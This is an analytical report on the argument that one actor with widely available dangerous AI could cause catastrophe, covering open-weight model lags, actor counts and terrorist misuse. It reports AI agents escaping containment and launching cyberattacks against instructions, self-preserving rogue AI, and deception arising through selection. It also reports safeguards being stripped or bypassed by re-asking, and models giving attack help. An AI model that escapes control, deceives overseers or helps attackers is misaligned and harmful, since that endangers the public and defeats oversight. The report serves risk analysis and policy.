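# The argument that one actor is enough: rogue AI once dangerous capabilities are widely available

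## What the argument says and where it comes from

Some researchers worry that a single person or organisation could one day cause a global catastrophe with artificial intelligence (AI). Their claim, single-actor sufficiency, is that if the means of building or directing a catastrophically dangerous AI become cheap and widespread, one actor who misuses them or loses control of the result is enough to cause disaster, whatever everyone else does. If so, policy could not rely only on good conduct at the leading AI companies, because every other actor who could get hold of the technology would also have to act safely.

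The most explicit advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. He set out the argument in a May 2023 post on his blog, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, had already published a version about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

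### Models, weights and alignment

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. A developer produces them through training, a long computation in which the model learns from data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor what they do, refuse some requests and block users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall them later. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Bengio places open weights roughly in the middle of a range that runs from fully closed models to models whose developers also share the training code and data. He grants that open weights have real benefits,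 since they speed up research, including his own group's safety research, and spread power a little.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and it can be open or closed. Once better models arrive, an older model no longer counts as frontier, but it keeps whatever dangerous abilities it had.

Developers use safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The developer controls all of these on a closed model, but anyone running an open-weight model can remove the filters, and further training can undo the rest. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, reported that researchers had stripped the safety protections from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release advanced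 models, also states that nobody can contain a model after its release and that others can retrain it to get around its safeguards.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI reliably do what people intend. A misaligned AI competently pursues something else. The term is ambiguous about whose intentions count, which matters later in this report. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running programs or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions.

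### Bengio's post, step by step

Bengio begins by defining a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous AI system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. "Autonomous" means that it acts without a person checking each action. A system counts as potentially rogue if it could behave this way, even if it never does.

He then states two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. He writes that to reject this, one would need either a supernatural ingredient in intelligence or a reason to think that intelligence depends on the particular material it runs on. The second is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have technical advantages. An AI can copy itself onto every machine it can access, pool what the copies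 learn, and read the whole internet fairly quickly.

The first of three claims is that someone could build a superintelligent AI, one smarter than humans in all areas, that sets and pursues its own goals. Goal-seeking already exists in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. Bengio adds that people will probably be able to state goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give such a system a malicious one.

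Claim 2 is that a system of this kind is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. His example is an AI told to fix climate change that designs a virus that kills much of the human population, because its instructions did not specify what counts as harm and humans were the main obstacle. He considers the objections that harm may follow but need not, and that researchers may solve alignment. He agrees with both, but replies that nobody has solved alignment yet and that the gap in power between the AI and people may amplify even a slight misalignment.

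Claim 3, which combines the first two, is that somebody could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known. The claim requires only that alignment can fail, which is easy to grant because researchers have found alignment difficult for two decades.

The whole chain is about what is possible, and it relies on superintelligence more than the single-actor argument needs to. Within months, Bengio relaxed this requirement in his Senate statement, where he pointed out that an AI could be poor at most things and still be very dangerous if it could design a deadly virus that spreads easily. So doubting hypothesis 2 isn't enough to dismiss the argument, because it can be made about any single capability that is dangerous enough.

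### From "could be built" to "will be built"

Bengio concedes in the post that just because someone could build a rogue AI doesn't mean anyone will. But he argues that once a recipe for one exists and almost anyone can get it, disaster requires only "one or a few genocidal humans" willing to follow it.

The fastest route to a rogue AI that Bengio describes is deliberate malice. Hatred, a sense of injustice, cults and psychotic episodes already drive some people to violence. He thinks the damage is limited today because such people are somewhat rare and individuals generally lack the means to harm humanity as a whole. A public recipe would give individuals those means, leaving only the rarity of such people as a limit. He contrasts this with the nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region at a time. He also did not expect safeguards to hold, because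 users had found ways around ChatGPT's within a few months of its release.

The other routes don't require anyone to intend harm. An AI may form unintended subgoals while pursuing the goal people gave it. Bengio imagines a military system that is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks and comes to treat the enemy's population as an obstacle. Armed forces and competing companies have reasons to build such agents anyway, because more autonomy can make a system more effective.

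Rogue AI could also come from attempts to make machines human-like. Many researchers like the idea of building machines with emotions or something like a personality. Evolution gave every animal a strong survival instinct, and Bengio thinks it would be dangerous to copy that instinct into something much smarter than people. The builder of such a machine may be fond of it and mean well.

The last route to rogue AI is competitive selection, in which thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers adjust AI systems, keep the versions that work best and share them. Those versions will tend to be more autonomous and better at deceiving people, so over many rounds the process could yield a rogue system that nobody designed. This route fits the single-actor argument poorly because a whole industry does the selecting, so it makes little sense to ask which firm made the fatal mistake.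 It explains why careless actors may become more common, but adds little support for the claim that one is enough.

Having several routes strengthens the conclusion, because adding a route can never lower the chance that at least one ends in disaster. The practical effect is larger, because each route involves different people and needs a different remedy, and a defender has to close them all. Screening customers for violent intent would not catch an overconfident company, while a reliable alignment method would help that company but would not stop a person who wants the AI to kill. Still, a long list of routes can make an outcome feel more likely than it is, and the post contains no estimate of how likely any of them is. A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio offers a way to combine such estimates but again leaves the numbers to the reader.

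### The older version: easy nukes

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without AI. His thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement had been enough to make one.

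In Bostrom's story, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if the US government banned nuclear physics, students would guess at the reason, and some would guess right. Somebody would publish the secret in protest, and scientists abroad would discover it themselves. Confiscating the materials would fail too, because glass and batteries are too common. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity.

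He traces this outcome to three features of the present world, which he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours. Second, global governance is limited, so states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have diverse motives. Most act largely from self-interest, but a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

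Bengio's post mostly takes for granted that somebody will act, and Bostrom gives a reason to expect it. There is a small but appreciable chance that a randomly chosen person would set off the bomb if they had it, whether from ideology, revenge, delusion, an extortion plot or curiosity. If enough people have the bomb, then, almost by the law of large numbers, some of them will want to use it.

In "easy nukes", though, civilization ends through the combined damage of hundreds of bombers who each destroy a city. The thought experiment therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that somebody will act than to the claim that one success is enough. Bostrom notes that the second claim depends on how destructive each incident is. He also regards it as an open question whether any technology will turn out like this, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will.

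A month after Bengio's post, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave a short version of the argument for AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They wrote that when numerous actors have access to a powerful technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation." They introduce the idea with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. It is hard to find a clearer example of the apocalyptic residual, but the cult lacked the means to do what it wanted, and the attack killed 13 people. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect AI to narrow this gap between will and means.

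They also describe a single actor who means no harm. Suppose that several research groups could each publish an AI system with biological skills, and that all but one think it too risky. The one that disagrees can publish anyway, so the least cautious group decides for everyone, and if it is wrong, the release can't be undone. The risk here depends on how many developers could release such a model, a much smaller number than the people who could misuse it once a single developer has released it.

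Hendrycks and colleagues cite ChaosGPT as evidence that people will try to create rogue AI. A month after the release of GPT-4, an open-source project got past the model's safety filters, turned it into an agent and instructed it to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets. Bengio took the project for a joke, and it probably was, but someone still gave the instruction. Nothing came of it because the model was not capable enough.

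### Whether Bengio still holds the view

Bengio still makes this argument, although his emphasis has shifted. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wrote that some operators may deliberately deploy self-preserving AI because they misjudge the danger, accept it, or even want AI to replace humanity. In April 2026, Fortune reported his warning that open models could ultimately pose a greater danger than Mythos, the Anthropic model then in the news for its hacking ability, because anyone can download open models and remove their safeguards.

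*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, asks states to agree that AI capable of large-scale harm is off limits to everybody, with "no one, no company and no country" free to build it. Catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists, comes first in his list of global threats, ahead of power concentration and loss of control. But most of the speech is about a handful of companies and countries that take reckless risks, and about AI agents from leading companies that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks contrary to their instructions. These careless frontier developers now get much more attention than the lone genocidal human of 2023.

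Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, shares the older worry with Bengio. He told the Estonian broadcaster ERR in November 2026 that open-weight models could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He was referring to biological weapons.

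### The argument as premises

None of these sources lists the argument's steps. Listing them is useful because they need different evidence, and a given AI capability may satisfy only some of them.

1. The capability exists. Some AI system can carry out a particular catastrophic act, or can give a person decisive help with it.
2. Many actors can obtain it. They need everything the act requires, which may include hardware, materials, money and skill as well as the model. An actor who has all of it is a capable actor.
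3. At least one capable actor will misuse the capability or lose control of it.
4. One success is enough. A single incident, if nobody stops it, grows to catastrophic size.
5. Defences will not stop it. Police, software patches, vaccines and other people's AI systems all fail or come too late.

Therefore safety must hold for every actor.

Every premise must hold for the same capability, so the conclusion is only as secure as the weakest premise. It is easy to switch capabilities partway through the argument. For example, a model that helps with fraud may satisfy premises 1 to 3 today, and a hypothetical superintelligence may satisfy premises 4 and 5, but that does not show that either one satisfies all the premises.

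Bengio himself doesn't treat premise 5 as certain. In the FAQ he accepts that a large and diverse set of safe AIs should help to counter a rogue one if their intelligence is comparable. He worries most about a sudden algorithmic improvement that puts one system far above the rest before anyone has time to adapt.

The argument also has a weak and a strong version, which writers on both sides tend to confuse. The weak version is that one actor *could* cause the catastrophe. It requires premises 1, 4 and 5, but no assumption about how many capable actors there are or what they want. The strong version is that one actor *probably will* cause it. This also requires premises 2 and 3, along with estimates of N, the number of capable actors, and p, the chance per year that any one of them triggers the catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. If N is six and all six are cautious laboratories, the weak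 version may be true and the strong one false.

Bengio's post establishes, at most, the weak reading. He replies to "could is not will" with a set of scenarios, which show that something can happen but not how often. Bostrom needs the strong reading because he defines the relevant vulnerability as one where the apocalyptic residual makes devastation "extremely likely". He gets it by stipulating a technology that nearly anyone can use. Determining whether any actual AI capability resembles that technology requires empirical evidence, which a thought experiment cannot provide.

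The weak reading is enough to justify watching a capability closely and keeping the number of capable actors small. Binding every actor on Earth is a far bigger undertaking, and justifying it requires either something like the strong reading or a harm so large that even a small probability of it is enough. Bengio often argues from the size of the harm. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, he said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

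### Why a safe recipe would not settle the matter

Bengio is now more hopeful than most that researchers can find a proven way to build safe AI, but he does not treat it as a solution to the whole problem. He told 80,000 Hours that he is convinced there is a technical path, based on a system he calls Scientist AI, which would learn to estimate what is true instead of imitating or pleasing people. He still treated catastrophic misuse as a separate danger and wanted treaties with verification.

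The 2023 post already gave the reason. Even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it isn't clear how we would prevent others from building the unsafe kind. Following the safe method would be voluntary, the unsafe method would still exist, and the person who most needs to follow the safe one is the least likely to do so.

A safe system can also become part of an unsafe one. In the FAQ, Bengio considers an AI that only answers questions and has no goals of its own. Somebody could turn it into an agent with any goal they chose by writing a small program that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve that goal, takes that action and reports what happened. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, did this with ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Scientist AI has the same weakness, and say that preventing misuse will take security measures and law as well as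 technical guardrails.

The ambiguity in "alignment" matters here too. In the Senate statement, Bengio describes an aligned AI as one that reliably follows its developers' intent, so success at alignment would give a malicious developer a more dependable weapon. In the 2023 post, he means alignment with human rights and values, and an AI aligned in that sense would refuse to help such a developer cause harm. But a malicious developer will not build that kind of AI, and if an honest developer builds one and releases the weights, someone else might remove the alignment by retraining it.

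A proven method would still lower p for everyone who wants to be safe but doesn't know how, which is probably most developers. It would lower p further if the safe system also performed better, as Bengio expects of his. It could also strengthen defences, since people could trust aligned AIs to look for attacks. Premises 3 and 5 would both become harder to defend. But the route Bengio began with would remain, because alignment research does not change p for someone who has the means to cause the catastrophe and wants to.

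## Counting who could use a dangerous capability

Premise 2 of the argument is that many actors can obtain the capability. The harm usually requires more than an AI model, so N can't be determined from the facts people often cite for this premise, that a model has hundreds of millions of users or that anyone can download it. For a capability that so far exists only in closed models, N also depends on how soon an open-weight model has it.

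### Four levels of access

The largest group is usually the people who can query (send requests to) a closed model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, which is nearly a tenth of humanity. Closed models have developer safeguards, so the number of users who can get dangerous help is smaller and depends on how well those safeguards work. A developer can also limit access to a much smaller group. ORF Middle East, a policy institute, reported in 2026 that only a few hundred approved organisations could use the American models with the strongest hacking skills.

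The next group can download an open-weight model for free and run it on hardware they pay for. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 750 billion parameters, according to Interconnects' newsletter article on its release, *GLM-5.3* (2026). A high-end gaming computer can handle roughly 40 billion, so most people who want to use such a model will rent chips or pay a hosting company to run it, which costs little.

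In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calculated the cost of running one long simulated cyberattack. It was about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, and about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. A hosting company can still monitor its customers and cut them off, but they can then find another host, or rent the chips and run the model privately.

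Retraining covers two very different activities. One is removing safeguards, which was cheap for Llama 2. This step may not be necessary, since when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. So almost anyone who can run an open-weight model can get it to comply.

Far fewer people can do the other activity, teaching a model new skills. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by greatly extending the training after the initial phase. Interconnects attributes the large improvement to more varied training tasks, more computing power and an unusually skilled team. A model can therefore become much more dangerous after release, but probably only in the hands of a well-resourced organisation.

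The smallest group can train a comparable model from scratch. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores on many standard tests into a single index. In its May 2026 data, the models within ten points of the top score came from a few American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Even if the number of companies at the frontier stays small, the number that can reach any *fixed* level of capability grows as training gets cheaper.

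If one of these companies publishes its model's weights, everyone who can run the model immediately gains the capability, so it is misleading to count developers and conclude that N is about ten.

### From access to capable actors

An actor with a model may still lack skill, money, materials or a way to get the weapon or attack to its targets. Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox web browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The attacks let a malicious website steal files from a visitor's computer. But Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to set up such a website and get people to visit it.

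Somebody who managed all this would be a capable actor for stealing files. To be a capable actor for catastrophe, they would have to make the same kind of attack work on a vastly larger scale or against something much more important. N is meaningful only for a specified harm, and it usually falls steeply as the harm gets bigger.

The obstacles are different for biological weapons. Even with good instructions, a novice still needs equipment, materials, practical laboratory skill and a way to spread the agent. Better models may supply some of these, for example by talking someone through a failed experiment, but not all of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

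N is the size of the overlap between the groups that have each requirement, so it can't be larger than the smallest group. Unfortunately, knowing the size of each group doesn't reveal the overlap. Suppose that a million actors can run a certain model, and that one in a hundred of them has the skill, one in a hundred has the materials and one in a hundred has a means of delivery. If the three requirements are independent, we multiply:

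1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 capable actor

If the same people have all three, there are 10,000. The true number is probably in between, because people with laboratory skills are more likely than others to have access to materials. These numbers are invented, but an honest estimate of N may also span several orders of magnitude, even with good data on access.

A new model greatly changes N, the number of actors who could use a dangerous capability, only if it supplies whatever they lacked. Many cyberattacks have been limited by a lack of expertise, so a model that provides it could raise N enormously. If a biological weapon is limited mainly by materials, added expertise may hardly matter until those materials become easier to get.

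An actor can be a group, so no single member needs to have everything required. Accidents need a separate count, because someone who loses control of an AI agent needs no plan for delivery if the agent can spread by itself. For the same model, more actors may therefore be able to cause a catastrophe through carelessness than through malice.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many actors could use a dangerous capability. They count file transfers, so one laboratory that downloads a model a hundred times adds a hundred to the total. They also miss a criminal who uses the model through a hosting company. Most people who download a model also don't meet the other requirements for using the capability.

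### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed model's developer controls who can use a new capability only until an open-weight model reaches the same level. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking an open-weight model and finding how much earlier a closed model first did equally well.

Epoch AI has published a series of these estimates. It put the average lag in overall ability at three months in October 2025 and updated the figure in May 2026. Its findings page, *Open-weight models*, also includes a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) applies Epoch AI's approach to hacking skills, which AISI measures with its own tests. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

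| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability, 2023 to 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best open-weight model | about 3 months |

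Epoch AI's two estimates of overall ability depend heavily on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark data, and counted the two models as level if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

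This is a lenient test. If the open-weight model must actually score higher, the lag grows from four months to six. A rough calculation from the average gap gives about seven months, since the gap was 8 index points and Epoch AI found in separate work that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. The headline figure of four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag that fits the data than to a best guess.

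The rise from three months to four is too small to show a trend. The October 2025 estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and it averaged over almost three years in which the lag varied widely. On Epoch AI's index, the lag disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. The same model was 71 days behind on Raschka's index.

### Why the estimates disagree

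Part of the disagreement comes from differences between skills. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as a closed model from November 2025. Open-weight models may be further behind at long attacks than at short tasks, though AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

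The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so an average over all days will be longer than an average over release days.

The choice of test makes a larger difference. One comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. This is probably because open-weight developers train more heavily towards the public tests. Some of the extra lag could be an artefact, because private testers often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a host may run a model imperfectly. Epoch AI still cites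 the weaker private scores as a reason to think its own estimate is too low. Private tests are probably the better guide to dangerous skills, because developers cannot train towards a real attack as they can towards a public benchmark.

Old benchmarks can also distort comparisons across years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging all models by a single set of tests, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Once nearly every model gets close to full marks on a test, the test can no longer show a gap between them.

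All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, which comes after its developer first had the capability. Interconnects judges that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The published lag would be four months, but the open-weight developer was seven months behind.

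That longer lag is evidence of who is ahead in building AI, but it doesn't give the public any more time, because N rises in August either way. The three hidden months help defenders only if the company warns them or gives them early access.

### What a matching score leaves out

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, which completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. But AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attacker. An open-weight model that matched a closed one on this test could therefore still perform very differently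 against a bank.

Benchmark scores can also understate the danger of an open-weight model. A closed model may be better at hacking but less useful to a criminal, because it refuses to help or its developer notices the attack. Estimating N requires comparing what each model will do for a malicious user, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

### When the capability reaches home computers

Renting chips leaves a payment trail and gives the hardware's owner a chance to intervene, but running a model at home does neither. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best models that fit on a single gaming card costing under $2,500. The smaller models matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more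 likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

That estimate dates from August 2025, and at the end of October 2026, Epoch AI's list of findings had no newer one for home hardware. Other evidence points in the same direction. GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with a third of its parameters. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The study covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, so the price of hacking ability may change at a different rate.

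### Turning a lag into a date

Adding the lag to the date on which a closed model first showed the capability gives an estimate of when open-weight models will have it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with exceptional hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. Adding AISI's four to seven months gives a window from 7 August to 7 November. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that openly available models with similar skills had arrived. The method worked here, but AISI had cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

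Now suppose that a closed model first shows some dangerous skill on 1 January 2027.

- With AISI's lag of four to seven months, the skill becomes downloadable between 1 May and 1 August 2027.
- With the eight to ten months from private tests, the window is 1 September to 1 November.
- If an open-weight developer does as well as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the date is 6 March.
- If Epoch AI's finding about gaming cards still holds, the skill reaches home computers between July 2027 and January 2028.

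Which date to use depends on the decision. Someone who has to repair vulnerable software before attackers get the skill should plan for the early date, because being late does much more harm than being early. The middle of the range makes more sense for forecasting when harm will occur.

Even an accurate average lag is a bad deadline, because some models arrive sooner. Raschka lists lags at release of 71, 130, 95, 175 and 64 days for five prominent open-weight models. The average is 107 days, but three of the five arrived sooner.

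There is also no reason to expect the lag to stay constant. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in 2026, while the comparison on 17 benchmarks found that the overall gap had grown since January 2025. Few companies publish the weights of models near the frontier, so any one of them could change the lag by keeping its next model closed or releasing it early. Raschka finds that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, trails the frontier by about six months, compared with three for the best Chinese one. The lag could therefore double if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, even if developers' technical knowledge stayed the same.

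From that date on, access to the model no longer limits N. Keeping N small then means making one of the other requirements scarce, for instance by controlling dangerous materials or fixing the software that attackers would exploit.

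## Estimating how likely any one actor is to cause the harm

Premise 3 is that at least one capable actor will misuse the capability or lose control of it. How plausible this is depends partly on p, the chance per year that a given capable actor triggers the catastrophe. Using the same p for every actor would be misleading because they differ so much. Some want to kill as many people as possible, others lose control of a system they meant for something else, and a few would release a dangerous AI because they think doing so is right.

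In his FAQ, Bengio asks experts for separate estimates of the chance that someone on Earth will deliberately instruct a superhuman AI to do something catastrophic and the chance that someone will carelessly make one that is autonomous and dangerously misaligned. Separating malice from carelessness is helpful. But the chance that "someone on Earth" acts depends on the number of actors as well as on p, the chance that each one acts, so the answers would not be estimates of p.

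*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a standard model of terrorism risk with three quantities: how often people attempt an attack, how often attempts succeed, and how severe a successful attack is. For deliberate attacks, p is the product of the first two. If one capable actor in 100,000 makes an attempt each year and one attempt in ten succeeds, p is one in a million. Severity matters for a separate question, whether one success is enough.

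### Groups that wanted mass death

The motives Bengio lists for deliberately building a rogue AI include anger, hatred, sociopathy and psychotic episodes. Most people with these motives want something far short of ending civilization. Only the group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" would pursue that end whatever they had to sacrifice. Rates of murder or terrorism are therefore a poor guide to p, the probability that any one actor causes the harm.

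Groups that tried to get weapons of mass destruction are better evidence. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, but it failed to produce botulinum toxin. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of the cult's building in Tokyo, but they had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult did make sarin, a nerve gas, but for the 1995 subway attack it had only an impure batch, which members carried onto trains in plastic bags and released by piercing the bags with umbrellas.

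Al-Qaeda also wanted biological weapons. Before September 2001 it recruited people with scientific training and started work on anthrax in Afghanistan, but it had no usable weapon when the American-led invasion drove it out. Its deadliest attack used hijacked airliners, which fits the sceptical view in a May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Semafor, 2026), analysts said the movement is now fractured and could not mount an operation as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, although they considered the threat from new technologies just as dangerous.

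So even well-funded groups have attempted mass murder, but very few attempts have succeeded. Both groups struggled to turn their knowledge of how a weapon works into a working weapon. They lacked what researchers call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites work by Ouagrham-Gormley that identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

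### Whether AI separates competence from good sense

A common objection to the single-actor argument is that people who want mass death are rarely competent enough to cause it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts this as a description of the past and argues that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose.

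There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of October 2001, which killed five people, according to a September 2026 article in CTC Sentinel. Ivins had the training that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. His case shows that the correlation lowers p among experts but does not bring it to zero.

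Amodei worries that AI will break the correlation by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist. If he is right, a more capable model raises p as well as N. Suppose that 1,000 experts can carry out some attack, each with a one in ten million chance of doing so per year. A new model then enables 99,000 more people, each with a one in a million chance because nothing has selected them for stability. The average p rises almost tenfold. These numbers are invented, but they show why an estimate of p made when only experts could carry out the attack can't simply be applied to a larger group.

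There is good evidence that AI supplies knowledge. In a trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. In August 2025, OpenAI tested models on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and the best ones scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts. OpenAI's open-weight model was 1.2 points behind its best closed one.

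These tests measure answers, though, and Aum Shinrikyo failed at practical work, in a laboratory and on a roof. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If that likelihood was very small to begin with, it would still be small after tripling. But he also believes that models without safeguards are approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* is more cautious, arguing that planning help from AI raises the rates of attempts and of success but that major barriers to carrying out an attack remain.

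### Whether people would use the ability

Even if AI gave everyone the ability to commit mass murder, it might be that no one would use it. Amodei calls this the best objection to his view and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, can't easily target particular victims, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. It may also take months of work, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience for that.

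Amodei considers this weak protection. A loner's motives can change unpredictably, and ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk once the chance adds up over millions of people and several years. Amodei runs a company that sells closed models with safeguards, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His view is also a judgement about human behaviour, which no test of a model can confirm.

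Some violent people are willing to use AI. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich (2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*) that they began using AI years ago. Bond (2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*) reported that Florida had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over accusations that ChatGPT advised the alleged gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* describes a Montreal teenager whom police arrested on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help.

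AI models often produce answers that would help an attacker. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators, according to Juelich. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Almost a third would have given a terrorist meaningful help, according to CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, even though the testers asked each question only once and didn't try to bypass the safeguards. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed the test.

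The testers wrote these prompts themselves, so the results show what help is available but are little evidence of how many people want it. The real cases involve shootings and guerrilla warfare, which fall far short of catastrophe. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative, and these cases are more consistent with that than with a sudden jump.

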